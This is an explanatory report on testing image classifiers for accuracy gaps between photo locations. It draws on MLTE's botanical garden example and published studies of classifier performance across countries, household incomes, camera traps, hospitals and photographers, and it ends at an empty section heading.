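# Testing Image Classifiers for Fairness Across Photo Locations, and Drawing Representative Test Sets

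## What does it mean to test an image classifier place by place?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as the name of a flower species or a kind of household object. Developers train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. To measure how well it labels new pictures, they run it on a test set, a separate labelled collection held back from training, and count the right answers. Carpentries Incubator's *Model evaluation and fairness* defines accuracy as the fraction of predictions that are correct, so 895 right answers out of 1,000 make an accuracy of 0.895. When the list of labels is long, developers often use a more lenient measure, top-K accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the classifier's K best guesses. "Accuracy" below always means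 the strict measure, with one guess per photo.

That single figure is an average over the whole test set, so it can be high even when the classifier fails on most photos from one place. Testing place by place can catch this. The tester sorts the test photos by capture location, the place where someone took the photo, which may be as small as a garden section or as large as a country. Photos that share a capture location and are scored together form a group, and the group accuracy is the fraction of them that the classifier labels correctly. Reporting a model's performance separately for each group is called disaggregated evaluation.

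Testing a classifier place by place takes little extra computation. The tester uses the same photos, labels and classifier answers, but calculates accuracy separately for each location group. This requires knowing where each photo comes from. It may also require more photos, because each group's accuracy depends only on that group's photos, and a test set large enough for one average may be far too small for twenty. The team learns where the errors are and can set an accuracy floor, a minimum that every group must reach.

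### The garden scenario

A small, complete example of such a requirement comes from MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt"), a software package and procedure for testing machine-learning models. In the example, visitors to a botanical garden borrow cheap handheld devices on site and photograph flowers with an app, which uses a classifier to identify the flowers. One requirement for the classifier is titled "Model Impartial to Photo Location".

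It takes the form of a quality attribute scenario. "Quality attribute" is software engineers' term for a measurable property of a system beyond its basic function, such as speed or robustness, and the scenario is a template for turning a vague wish about that property into a statement that someone can check. MLTE's template has six parts:

| Part | What it records | In the garden |
| --- | --- | --- |
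| System quality | The property under test | Fairness |
| Stimulus | What arrives at the model | A picture from the garden |
| Source of stimulus | Where it comes from | The flower identification app |
| Environment | The circumstances | Normal operations |
| Response | What the model does | It identifies the flower |
| Response measure | How to judge the response | Correct at least 90% of the time, regardless of garden location |

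The last row is ambiguous in two ways. "At least 90% of the time" could apply to all photos pooled together or to the photos from each location separately. Only the second reading makes this a test of impartiality, because a classifier can reach 90% on the pooled photos while performing very badly at one location. "Garden location" could mean a section of one garden or one of several gardens. From here on, it means a section of a single garden.

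Testing the classifier in this scenario requires test data, a measurement and a pass condition. The data are labelled flower photos sorted by section, with a number from each section that is "representative" of it, which can mean more than one thing. The measurement is the group accuracy of each section. The classifier passes if its group accuracy is at least 0.9 in every section, though the people running the garden could have chosen a higher or lower threshold.

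In MLTE, a developer writes this down as a test case with a name, a goal, a link back to the scenario, a threshold and, optionally, a measurement function. The software runs the function, stores the result as evidence, compares it with the threshold and puts the outcome in a report. The package's sample test case compares one accuracy with a threshold of 0.98. The garden needs four comparisons, or one that uses the lowest of the four accuracies. Either way, the comparison ignores sample size unless the team adds a rule for it, so nine correct answers out of ten photos pass a threshold of 0.9 just as 9,000 out of 10,000 do.

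In MLTE's procedure, the model's developers first negotiate the threshold with the people who will own or depend on the system, and they record what they agree on a form called the Negotiation Card. If the test results disappoint them, they negotiate again and may reconsider whether the requirement was realistic. Under this procedure, a garden whose classifier fails in one section can either retrain the classifier or lower the threshold, but the card and the report will show which it did.

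Dotterrer, in *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)*, traces MLTE to a group of Carnegie Mellon University students and US Army colleagues who wanted to bring some of the rigour of ordinary software engineering to machine learning. Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, from the Army's AI Integration Center, the Army Cyber Institute at West Point and Carnegie Mellon, introduced it in 2023 in *MLTEing Models*. They called it a beginning and said that practitioners still had to evaluate it. Their version sorted a model's properties into functionality, robustness and costs, with no separate heading for fairness.

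A team at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre funded by the US defence department, now develops the open-source package. According to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, version 2.0.0 came out on 2 May 2025 and version 2.5.0 on 13 February 2026; MLTE has since reached 2.7.0. It is harder to establish how well it works in practice. Lewis (2024), in *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models*, reported that the Army's AI Integration Center uses it in its model development "with very positive feedback and results", but this is a developer's description on a conference slide, without supporting figures.

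The package comes with a demonstration called GardenBuddy. MLTE's *Creating a new Demo* prescribes a separate notebook (a document that mixes code and text) for each quality attribute, and gives a fairness notebook as an example. It also points to a sample Negotiation Card filed under "OxfordFlower", presumably named after a well-known collection of flower photos from Oxford. Voxel51, which makes tools for image datasets, describes that collection as 102 categories of flowers common in the United Kingdom, with 40 to 258 images in each. A species label does not show which part of a garden a photo comes from. To test by location with photos like these, testers must either record the location when taking each picture or assign the photos to sections by some rule. If they use a rule, the result is only as meaningful as that rule. Assigning all the orchids to the glasshouse, for instance, would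 make the test measure how well the classifier recognizes orchids.

### How an average hides a bad section

Suppose the garden has four sections. The names and numbers are invented. Each section has a share of use (the fraction of all photos in real use that come from it) and a group accuracy. The last two columns are calculated from these two values.

| Section | Share of use | Group accuracy | Share × accuracy | Wrong labels per 10,000 photos |
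| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rose garden | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 250 |
| Meadow | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.279 | 210 |
| Woodland | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 | 150 |
| Glasshouse | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | 150 |
| Whole garden | 1.00 | | 0.924 | 760 |

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, with each group's share of use as its weight. Write w_g for the share of use of group g and a_g for its group accuracy. Then

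overall accuracy = Σ w_g × a_g,

where the sum runs over all groups and the shares add up to 1. For the garden this gives 0.475 + 0.279 + 0.135 + 0.035 = 0.924.

The classifier comfortably meets a requirement of 0.9 for pooled accuracy. It would fail a requirement of at least 0.9 in every section, because its accuracy in the glasshouse is only 0.70. A visitor there gets a wrong name for three flowers in ten, six times the error rate in the rose garden. The woodland, at exactly 0.9, passes.

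The formula also shows that overall accuracy can stay high when accuracy on a small group is low. The three larger sections together contribute 0.889, so the glasshouse has to contribute only 0.011 to bring the total up to 0.9. With a share of 0.05, it does so at an accuracy of 0.22. The app could misname almost four out of five glasshouse flowers and still meet a 90% target for the whole garden. In general, a group with share w can lower the overall accuracy by at most w, however badly the classifier does on it.

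Raising accuracy in the glasshouse from 0.70 to 0.90 adds 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 to the overall accuracy. Raising it in the rose garden from 0.95 to 0.97 adds the same amount, 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01. A team that looks only at overall accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer one improvement to the other, and will probably choose the easier one. If every section must meet a minimum accuracy, only the glasshouse improvement changes whether the classifier passes.

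The weights are shares of real use, which may differ from the make-up of the test set. If the tester collects equally many photos from each section and counts the right answers, the pooled accuracy for the same classifier is around 0.87, the plain average of the four accuracies. To recover 0.924, the tester has to weight each section's accuracy by its share of use. The table also gives true accuracies, which the tester could find only by checking every photo that visitors ever take. A real test estimates them from a limited number of photos. Because the woodland's true accuracy is exactly at the floor, a few unlucky photos are enough to turn its pass into a fail.

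### Why places come under fairness

This report applies the word "fairness" to places partly because of how one paper defines it. The word usually concerns people, and a glasshouse has no interests that a flower app could harm. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2026) sets out 30 testable properties of a machine-learning component, which MLTE now uses to organise its tests. The paper defines a component as fair if its results show no bias towards particular populations. Its examples of what may distinguish a population are race, gender and income, and the list is explicitly open-ended. Photos from one section of a garden are a population in the statistical sense, so the definition can cover them.

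Lewis and colleagues built the list from 163 properties in three international standards and two earlier studies. They wrote each property on a card, then merged and sorted the cards in several rounds. For each property, they asked whether a developer can test it on the component alone or only on the finished system. They concluded that fairness can be tested on the component, but the requirement itself comes from the system around it. In the garden example, a developer can compute four accuracies with only the classifier and some photos, but needs somebody from the garden to explain which sections exist and what visitors will put up with.

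Testing place by place could arguably be called a test of robustness rather than fairness. The same quality model defines robustness as continuing to perform correctly under specified faults or conditions, and being in a glasshouse is a condition. The robustness label is somewhat reasonable for the garden, where the same visitor may walk through all four sections in an afternoon and no one is consistently worse off. It is much less reasonable when people regularly use the same place. A patient goes to the nearest hospital, and a household takes photos in its own kitchen, so low accuracy for a place is low accuracy for the people who live in or depend on it. The arithmetic is the same under either name, but the fairness label directs attention to the worst-served group, however small its share of use.

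Practitioners rarely mentioned fairness when Lewis and colleagues asked them, in an open question, which properties they usually test or should test. The survey ran in August and September 2025 and drew 128 answers from 22 invited people at a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation. Accuracy and similar measures of predictive quality accounted for 24 answers, about 19%. Fairness came up twice and bias, which was counted separately, came up seven times. Together, that makes nine mentions of the general idea, or 7%.

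The respondents then rated all 30 properties for importance, and the group that includes fairness drew the most mixed ratings and the most "not important" votes. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such tests may seem too difficult for the benefit they bring, or that developers may assume someone else dealt with the issue when collecting the data. That assumption would be unfortunate for photo locations, because the test is partly meant to reveal gaps in the collected data.

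The survey is weak evidence about the profession as a whole because it covers only twenty-two invited people from a few organisations. Lewis and colleagues list the small number as a threat to their conclusions. The survey question also mixed what people do with what they ought to do. One researcher sorted the free-text answers into categories and another checked them, but a different sorting could easily have put bias and fairness together. The counts also don't show how anyone measures accuracy. A respondent who answered "accuracy" may well compute it separately for every site where the model runs, but the answer would still be counted under predictive quality.

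## Do image classifiers do worse on photos from some places?

In most studies, image classifiers do worse on photos from some places than from others. Published gaps between the best-served and worst-served places range from about 2 percentage points to more than 30. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because some tests are harder, some testers score more leniently, and the classifiers are trained on different mixes of places. In studies that compare countries, the classifier has usually seen some photos from every region in training, though far fewer from some than from others. Studies that compare single sites, such as wildlife cameras or hospitals, often keep the test site out of training altogether, which makes the test harder.

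### Countries and household incomes

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017), an early study from Google, tested two publicly available classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and one on Open Images. Both are huge collections of labelled web photos, and ImageNet has long been the field's main benchmark. For test photos, the team asked crowdworkers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched given labels and came from a community they identified with. The team also gathered web photos from 15 countries, using inferred locations.

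Both classifiers gave the correct label a much lower likelihood for the Hyderabad photos of bridegrooms than for the standard test photos. The ImageNet classifier tended to label the Hyderabad photos as chain mail armour. Likelihoods clustered near the top of the scale for photos of American bridegrooms but were spread along it for photos from Ethiopia and Pakistan.

This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't give the size of the gap, because Shankar and colleagues published plots of likelihoods without an accuracy for each country. They chose to show categories with noticeable differences, and some other categories looked much the same everywhere. Their method of finding photos may also have hidden part of the problem, since web search and an image classifier helped to select the test photos and would have left out pictures they failed to recognise. India supplied about 2% of the photos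 whose location the team could identify in each training collection, while the United States supplied 32% in Open Images and 45% in ImageNet.

Researchers began measuring these accuracies with Dollar Street, a collection of photos of everyday household items and activities, such as toothbrushes, soap and cooking. Photographers took them in people's homes and recorded the country and the household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) describes the full collection as 38,479 images from 63 countries in 291 topics. Household incomes range from about $27 to $19,671 a month. Researchers rarely use the whole collection. Several of the papers below use only the 96 topics that match ImageNet categories, about 21,000 photos, and one uses 1,600 photos. Two results reported on Dollar Street may therefore come from quite different tests.

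DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six object-recognition systems on an earlier version of Dollar Street, with photos from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were the cloud services of Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM as of February 2019, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. They dropped abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117 of the 135 classes. The scores are top-5 accuracies, meaning the share of photos for which human annotators judged that at least one of a system's top five guesses matched the true label.

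The researchers sorted the photos by household income into bins of about 2,370 photos each. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. Differences between countries were larger. Accuracy was about 15 points higher in the United States than in Somalia or Burkina Faso according to the paper's results section, or 15 to 20 points higher according to its introduction.

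The income result is more reliable than the country result. The 264 homes were spread across 54 countries, about five per country, so a national figure may largely reflect the belongings of a few families. The annotators all lived in the United States and may have judged unfamiliar objects differently, although DeVries and colleagues thought the effect very small. A few labels also describe what an object is for. A "refrigerator" in a poor household may be a pot that keeps food cool, and a system that labels it "pot" is marked wrong. The five companies' training photos are not public, so outsiders can't tell which countries they covered.

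GeoDE, a later collection, has 61,940 crowd-sourced photos of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over six world regions. In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested two models on these photos. One was a classifier whose final layer they had trained on matching ImageNet categories. The other was CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images and can sort pictures into any categories the tester names in words. Their accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

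| Model | Africa | East Asia | Southeast Asia | West Asia | Americas | Europe | Europe minus Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-trained | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 7.2 |
| CLIP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 7.1 |

Each region has around 10,000 photos, so chance would rarely shift one of these figures by more than a point and can't explain a gap of 7 points. Both models did almost as badly in East Asia as in Africa. Most of the East Asian photos come from China, Japan and South Korea, so low household income is unlikely to be the only cause. ImageNet's photos come mostly from North America and Western Europe, though neither model's training data excluded a region by design.

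Gaps for single objects can be far wider. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but only 60% in Africa and 59% in Southeast Asia. It recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia. CLIP also did poorly on some objects on average, recognising only 37% of dustbins.

With 40 objects and six regions, some large differences in accuracy will appear by chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore checked how much variation chance alone would produce. For each object, they shuffled the photos into six random groups and computed CLIP's accuracy in each group. They did this 500 times and took the interval that held 95% of the resulting accuracies. For 31 of the 40 objects, CLIP's accuracy in at least one real region fell outside that interval.

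That count is a little high. Each object has results for six regions, and each result has a 5% chance of falling outside the interval by luck, so about a quarter of the objects, or roughly ten, would have at least one result outside it even if geography made no difference. The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of comparisons. Correcting for the number of objects widened the interval to 99.9%, and 21 of the 40 objects still varied more than chance would explain. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one. So at least half of these everyday objects looked different enough across regions to change how often CLIP recognised them.

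### Have better models closed the gap?

CLIP was 15 to 17 points more accurate than the ImageNet-trained model in every region of GeoDE, but both models were 7 points less accurate on photos from Africa than on photos from Europe. Papers that report "improvement" may mean either higher accuracy everywhere or a smaller gap between regions.

An accuracy gap measured in percentage points also depends on how accurate the model is overall. The gap must be zero for a model that gets everything wrong or everything right, so it tends to be widest somewhere in between. A weak model may look fair simply because it fails everywhere. This helps explain results that otherwise seem to conflict.

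*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest study, testing 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. It measured the gap as accuracy in Europe, the best region, minus accuracy in Africa, the worst. On Dollar Street, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better in both regions, but European accuracy rose almost twice as fast, so the gap widened. The gap averaged 14.5 percentage points for ResNets, an older family of networks, and was 17.0 points for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points. Accuracy in the two regions rose at much more similar rates there, and higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a smaller gap.

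Richards and colleagues stress that the Dollar Street gap more than tripled between the weakest models and the best ones. That comparison is correct but can mislead, because the weakest models have low accuracy everywhere, which leaves little room for a gap. The gap's growth from ResNets to the best CLIP model, 2.5 points, is a more cautious measure of how it changed as models improved. They also found no sign that larger models or larger training sets narrow the gap. If anything, the average gap was larger with them, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend.

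They then tried five common training methods for making classifiers more robust. These had little effect, and most helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. The exception was AugMix, which reduced the gap from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE.

Retraining only a model's last layer on part of Dollar Street did far more. Average accuracy on the remaining Dollar Street photos rose from 23% to 77%, and the gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Some of the accuracy gain must come from learning Dollar Street's list of labels, and the test photos came from the same collection as the training photos. But the retrained model's accuracy also rose from 65% to 77% on GeoDE, which it had not been trained on, and its gap there fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points. This is the best evidence in the study that suitable training photos can narrow a gap, although it comes from one model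 and an experiment that the researchers call early.

*DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing training data from the web, found similar results. Its models had a smaller gap on Dollar Street than a ResNet trained on ImageNet, but they did worse than a model fine-tuned on Dollar Street. Both its models and the ImageNet ones had smaller gaps on GeoDE than on Dollar Street.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) suggests that the widening has continued among ordinary ImageNet models. It proposes a score, computed from ImageNet photos alone, that predicts how well a model will do on unfamiliar data. In one test, with 27 models and 1,600 Dollar Street photos, the score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on those photos, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. It also had a correlation of 0.75 with the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between high-income and low-income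 households. Better models thus improved on photos from all homes, and improved most on photos from richer ones.

Mahbub and Biswas describe the relative gap, by contrast, as stable, because its correlation with the score (−0.38) was not statistically significant. But with 27 models, a correlation of that size only just misses the usual threshold. It is quite possible that the relative gap narrows modestly as the score rises, and the test was too small to settle whether it does.

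Results for newer and larger models look better at first. *DINOv3* (2025) gives accuracies for three generations of image encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of numbers for a simpler program to classify. The test divides households into three income bands and the world into the same four regions as Dollar Street. The table shows the top and bottom groups. The ratio of errors, calculated here from the accuracies, is the low-income error rate divided by the high-income error rate.

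| Model | Low income | High income | Gap in points | Ratio of errors | Africa | Europe | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

Here accuracy rose in every group and the gaps shrank as well. Low-income households gained almost 10 points over the three generations and high-income ones about 4. The narrowing is genuine, but part of it probably comes from the top group running out of room. Between DINOv2 and DINOv3, accuracy for high-income households moved by only 0.4 points. Measured by errors, nothing has narrowed: a photo from a poor household was three times as likely to get a wrong label with SEERv2, and is slightly more than three times as likely with DINOv3. (The text of *DINOv3* mentions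 a drop of 23% for the low-income group. That is the gap of 21.3 points expressed as a share of 90.9.)

*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports less encouraging results. SigLIP models, like CLIP, learn from web images with text, and the testers scored them "zero-shot", giving them the category names but no example photos. On the 96-topic version of Dollar Street, one mid-sized model's accuracy rose from 52.1% in the first version to 55.2% in the second, while its largest gap between income levels fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points. The gap is between 28 and 33 points across all second-version models.

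In all eight cases where *SigLIP 2* lists an old and a new model of the same size and image resolution, the new one has the smaller income gap. The reductions range from 0.2 to 1.6 points and average about 0.8. These improvements are tiny, and the paper's discussion appropriately describes the benefits as very minor or absent.

More training data may not fix this, even though a big enough collection should contain plenty of photos from everywhere. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of more data in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained models of three sizes on 1, 10 or 100 billion distinct web images with text. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so training on the smaller collections repeated the same images. The table shows the gap in points between the best and worst group,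 by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE.

| Test and model size | 1 billion images | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dollar Street, small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Dollar Street, medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street, large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| GeoDE, medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE, large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling to 100 billion images improves the disparity. On GeoDE the disparity tends to shrink, but by less than a point from the first column to the last. On Dollar Street only the small model clearly improved. The medium one got slightly worse, and the large one ended where it began. The same paper reports statistically significant gains in "cultural diversity", but that heading includes tests of guessing where a photo was taken, which is a different skill from recognising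 the objects in it. The large model became noticeably better at guessing locations, while its error rate for naming objects on Dollar Street only fell from 50.0% to 47.4%.

None of these experiments excluded particular countries from the training data. The web images that Wang and colleagues used were not filtered by language, but English made up 35% of the data and Telugu, which tens of millions of people in India speak, made up less than 0.04%.

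Recent evidence that classifiers have become more accurate is much stronger than evidence that the gaps between groups have narrowed. Newer models are more accurate in nearly every reported group, including the poorest households. The gap has narrowed on tests where the best-served group was already close to 90% accuracy, but has hardly changed on tests where even that group has plenty of room to improve. Setting a minimum accuracy for each group would reveal the remaining differences. With a minimum of 0.9, DINOv3 passes for high-income households and for Europe, but fails for the other two income bands and the other three regions. These figures are for image encoders up to 2025. Larger multimodal systems often contain similar encoders, but their gaps could be bigger or smaller.

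### Single cameras, hospitals and collecting teams

The problem is more severe for wildlife researchers, because a camera trap photographs the same patch of ground for months. Beery, Van Horn and Perona made this a standard experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), testing classifiers on new photos from the cameras used in training and on photos from cameras they had never seen. The classifiers made far more errors on photos from the unseen cameras. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues later included a similar test, iWildCam, in their benchmark collection WILDS (2021), which also held out whole cameras. WILDS also contains FMoW, a set of satellite images of buildings and land use, scored by world region. Its test images come from later years than its training images but cover the same regions. Accuracy still dropped on the later images, and it was lowest for Africa.

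Hospitals, like cameras, differ in their equipment and routines. Mahbub and Biswas cite Zech and colleagues (2018), among others, for the finding that chest X-ray classifiers get worse when they move to outside hospitals. In their own study, they compared 44 models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), their home data, and on collections from elsewhere. Models that ranked higher on the NIH X-rays also tended to rank higher on X-rays from Vietnam, from Stanford and from a third collection, MIMIC-CXR, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.89. Scores obtained elsewhere could therefore help a hospital choose among such models, but they would not show how accurate the chosen model would be on its own patients, because a rank correlation stays high even if every model loses 20 points.

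In a fourth collection, from a pneumonia-detection challenge, the correlation was only 0.29. Mahbub and Biswas count this collection among four external hospitals, but the paper they cite for it describes new expert labels for the NIH's own X-rays. If the collection consists of those X-rays, the location hardly changed, while the task changed from detecting many diseases to detecting one. The low correlation would then be poor evidence about differences between hospitals, and a reason to check where "external" test images come from.

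In the study closest to the garden scenario, *AgrI Challenge*, Brahimi, Laabassi and colleagues (2026) organised a competition in Algiers. Twelve teams, including one made up of the organisers, photographed six tree species over two days. The teams chose their own devices, angles and sampling plans, and produced 50,673 images with more than 40 models of phone or camera. The researchers treated each team's photos as a separate group and tested two standard networks, DenseNet121 and the newer Swin Transformer, in two ways.

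They first trained on a single team's photos, setting aside 30% of them for an ordinary test and using all the other teams' photos for a harder one. They then trained on eleven teams together and tested on the one left out. The figures below are percentages averaged over the twelve teams.

| Training photos | Network | Accuracy on familiar teams | Accuracy on unseen teams | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
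| One team | DenseNet121 | 97.4 | 81.2 | 16.2 |
| One team | Swin Transformer | 98.6 | 87.2 | 11.4 |
| Eleven teams | DenseNet121 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 2.8 |
| Eleven teams | Swin Transformer | 98.8 | 97.0 | 1.8 |

A developer who trained and tested a classifier on one team's photos would have expected about 98% accuracy, but accuracy on other teams' photos averaged between 81% and 87%. For one pair of teams, DenseNet121's accuracy was only 48%.

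The size of these drops is somewhat inflated. Some teams had padded their collections with video frames or near-identical shots, and a random 30% of such a collection makes an easy test. Brahimi and colleagues report removing 7,209 duplicates, though their totals don't make clear whether the count of 50,673 images was taken before or after that. The improvement from using eleven teams may also come from quantity as well as variety, because the combined training sets had more than 30,000 photos and the single-team ones had between roughly 1,100 and 5,100. But quantity can't be the only factor. The PLT team had one of the largest collections, with 6,556 photos, and a DenseNet121 trained on it dropped by 23 points, slightly more than one trained on the smallest collection.

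Trained on photos from eleven teams, each network had to reach at least 90% accuracy on the twelfth. The Swin Transformer passed for all twelve teams, with a lowest accuracy of 92.6%. DenseNet121 passed for eleven and scored 87.6% on the other. That team was the hardest for both networks, and the two generally agreed closely on which teams were difficult, so the difficulty depends more on the photos than on the choice of network.

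All the teams worked on the grounds of one agronomy school, so their photos differed little in location and mainly in who took them, with which device and how. If a botanical garden's staff take the test photos with good cameras, a high score in every section may not carry over to visitors with cheap handhelds. A lower score in one section may also reflect how people photograph it rather than the flowers themselves. Brahimi and colleagues also cite a starker case from earlier research, in which models trained on PlantVillage, a collection of plant photos taken under controlled conditions, exceeded 99% accuracy on similar photos but fell to 54% on actual farms.

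Some classifiers do almost as well on photos from new places. In *LADI v2*, Scheele, Picchione and Liu (2024) trained classifiers to find damage, flooding, roads and similar features in aerial photos of US disasters. The training photos came from disasters between 2015 and 2022 and the 1,041 test photos from disasters in 2023, so every test disaster was new, though some of the states were not. They measured mean average precision, which ranks the photos for each label by the classifier's confidence and checks how consistently the true cases come first. A perfect score is 100. Their larger model scored 93.8 on held-out photos of the old disasters and 92.6 on photos of the new ones.

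Scores across the ten states in the test set ranged from 80 to 96, which Scheele and colleagues call robust. A 16-point spread is large for a result described that way, but some of it must be noise, because the average state has only about 100 test photos. Hawaii scored lowest. Its photos all came from one set of flights over the August 2023 wildfires, and the training data contained few fires, so its low score may have more to do with fire than with Hawaii. Scheele and colleagues don't try to separate the effects of fire and location. They advise anyone who wants to use the model in poorly represented conditions to collect more data and train it further.

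## Why does accuracy change with the place?

The best-supported explanation is that classifiers do worse on photos unlike those they were trained on, and most were trained largely on photos from a few rich countries. The labels in a test set may also fit the objects in some homes better than in others, so a classifier can be marked wrong for a sensible answer. Some places also have more objects that are hard to recognise, which lowers accuracy there even if the classifier recognises each kind of object equally well everywhere.

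### Hard places or unfamiliar ones?

If a classifier does worse on photos from Asia than on photos from the United States, the Asian photos may be harder, or the classifier may have been trained on too few photos like them. To find out which, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) ran the comparison in both directions in *GeoNet*. They collected photos of 205 kinds of scene and 600 kinds of object from each place. They took a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on photos from only one place, and tested it on photos from both. The accuracies are in per cent.

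| Task | Further training | Tested on US photos | Tested on Asian photos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes | US | 56.4 | 36.3 |
| Scenes | Asia | 21.0 | 49.6 |
| Objects | US | 56.4 | 37.0 |
| Objects | Asia | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Each network did far better on photos from the region it was trained on, so the Asian photos aren't simply harder. The drop for the Asian-trained scene network is probably exaggerated, because many labels on its training photos came from users' tags, which are less reliable than hand labels. Kalluri and colleagues also tried eight published methods for adapting a network to a new place using unlabelled photos. None beat the unadapted network.

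They describe the difference between two places with a formula:

P(photo, label) = P(surroundings | label) × P(object | label) × P(label).

Each factor can change with the place. Asian and American living rooms have different walls and floors, and candles and castles come in different designs. The class mix, P(label), is how often each class occurs. For example, railway stations are common in the Asian photos and baseball stadiums in the American ones. The formula assumes that, for a given label, an object's appearance is unrelated to its surroundings. In practice the two are often related (charcoal stoves are seldom found in fitted kitchens), so their effects are hard to separate.

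### Objects, surroundings and lighting

DeVries and colleagues give examples of both effects. One commercial system labelled a bar of soap from Nepal as cheese, bread or cake. Toothbrushes were hard to recognise in homes without a bathroom, where they appeared in unexpected surroundings.

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues looked for such differences systematically in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023). Ten annotators from South East Asia reviewed about 14,000 Dollar Street photos. For each class, they saw three prototypes, usually the photos that a standard network had labelled correctly with the most confidence. They marked which of 16 factors set each photo apart from the prototypes, including pose, background, colour, texture, darker lighting and occlusion (something partly hiding the object). On average, they marked 3.2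 factors per photo.

Most factors were about equally common at every income level. The clear exception was texture, which annotators marked in 10.2% of photos from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes.

Photos of some classes differed much more with income than photos of others. Roofs differed most, and vegetable plots hardly at all. In the quarter of classes that differed most, the drop in accuracy between income groups was three times as large as in the quarter that differed least.

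The researchers then checked which factors went with errors by CLIP, whose top-5 accuracy was 25.7 points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Their measure, the error ratio, is

(share of errors with the factor − share of all photos with the factor) ÷ share of all photos with the factor.

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among errors as elsewhere. A ratio of +1.7 means it is 2.7 times as common.

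| Photos | Factors that went with CLIP's errors |
| --- | --- |
| All | Texture +0.88, occlusion +0.76, smaller object +0.73 |
| Low income | Texture +1.7, occlusion +1.2, darker lighting +0.9 |
| High income | Smaller object +2.8 |
| Africa | Texture +1.6, occlusion +0.9, darker lighting +0.8 |
| Americas | Smaller object +1.2, multiple objects +0.3 |
| Europe | Smaller object +2.8, multiple objects +0.7 |

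The results for Africa closely match those for low-income homes, and the results for Europe match those for high-income homes. This is expected, because Dollar Street has no photos from low-income European homes and few from high-income African ones. The effects of region and income therefore can't be separated very well using the whole collection. To avoid this problem, DeVries and colleagues looked at India alone, using 2,221 photos. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, so income seems to matter within a country too.

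The texture ratios probably overstate the effect of texture. For sofas in Africa, the ratio is +7.2, so texture was 8.2 times as common among errors as in the comparison photos. If those photos showed only African sofas, CLIP could have misclassified at most 12% of them (1 in 8.2), yet Gustafson and colleagues list African sofas among CLIP's worst results. The comparison photos probably showed sofas from everywhere, in which case part of the ratio only reflects that unusual textures are more common on African sofas. If the income ratios were calculated the same way, the texture ratio for low-income homes would be about +1 even if texture had no effect on CLIP.

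Gustafson and colleagues also tested texture more directly by comparing an ordinary network with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photos marked for texture, top-5 accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. This suggests that texture causes some errors, but it is a small part of the explanation. Only about a tenth of low-income photos are marked for texture, so the gain is roughly 0.4 points across the whole income group. The result is also based on a few hundred photos at most.

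There is less evidence about cameras. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation between accuracy and a photo's DPI, a measure of resolution, but DPI is a poor measure of blur, noise or exposure. The drop in accuracy between teams in the Algiers tree-photography competition suggests that cameras and photographers may matter. Equipment can also leave marks unrelated to the subject. Gustafson and colleagues cite COVID-19 diagnosis models that relied on the font a hospital used on its images.

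### Where the training photos come from

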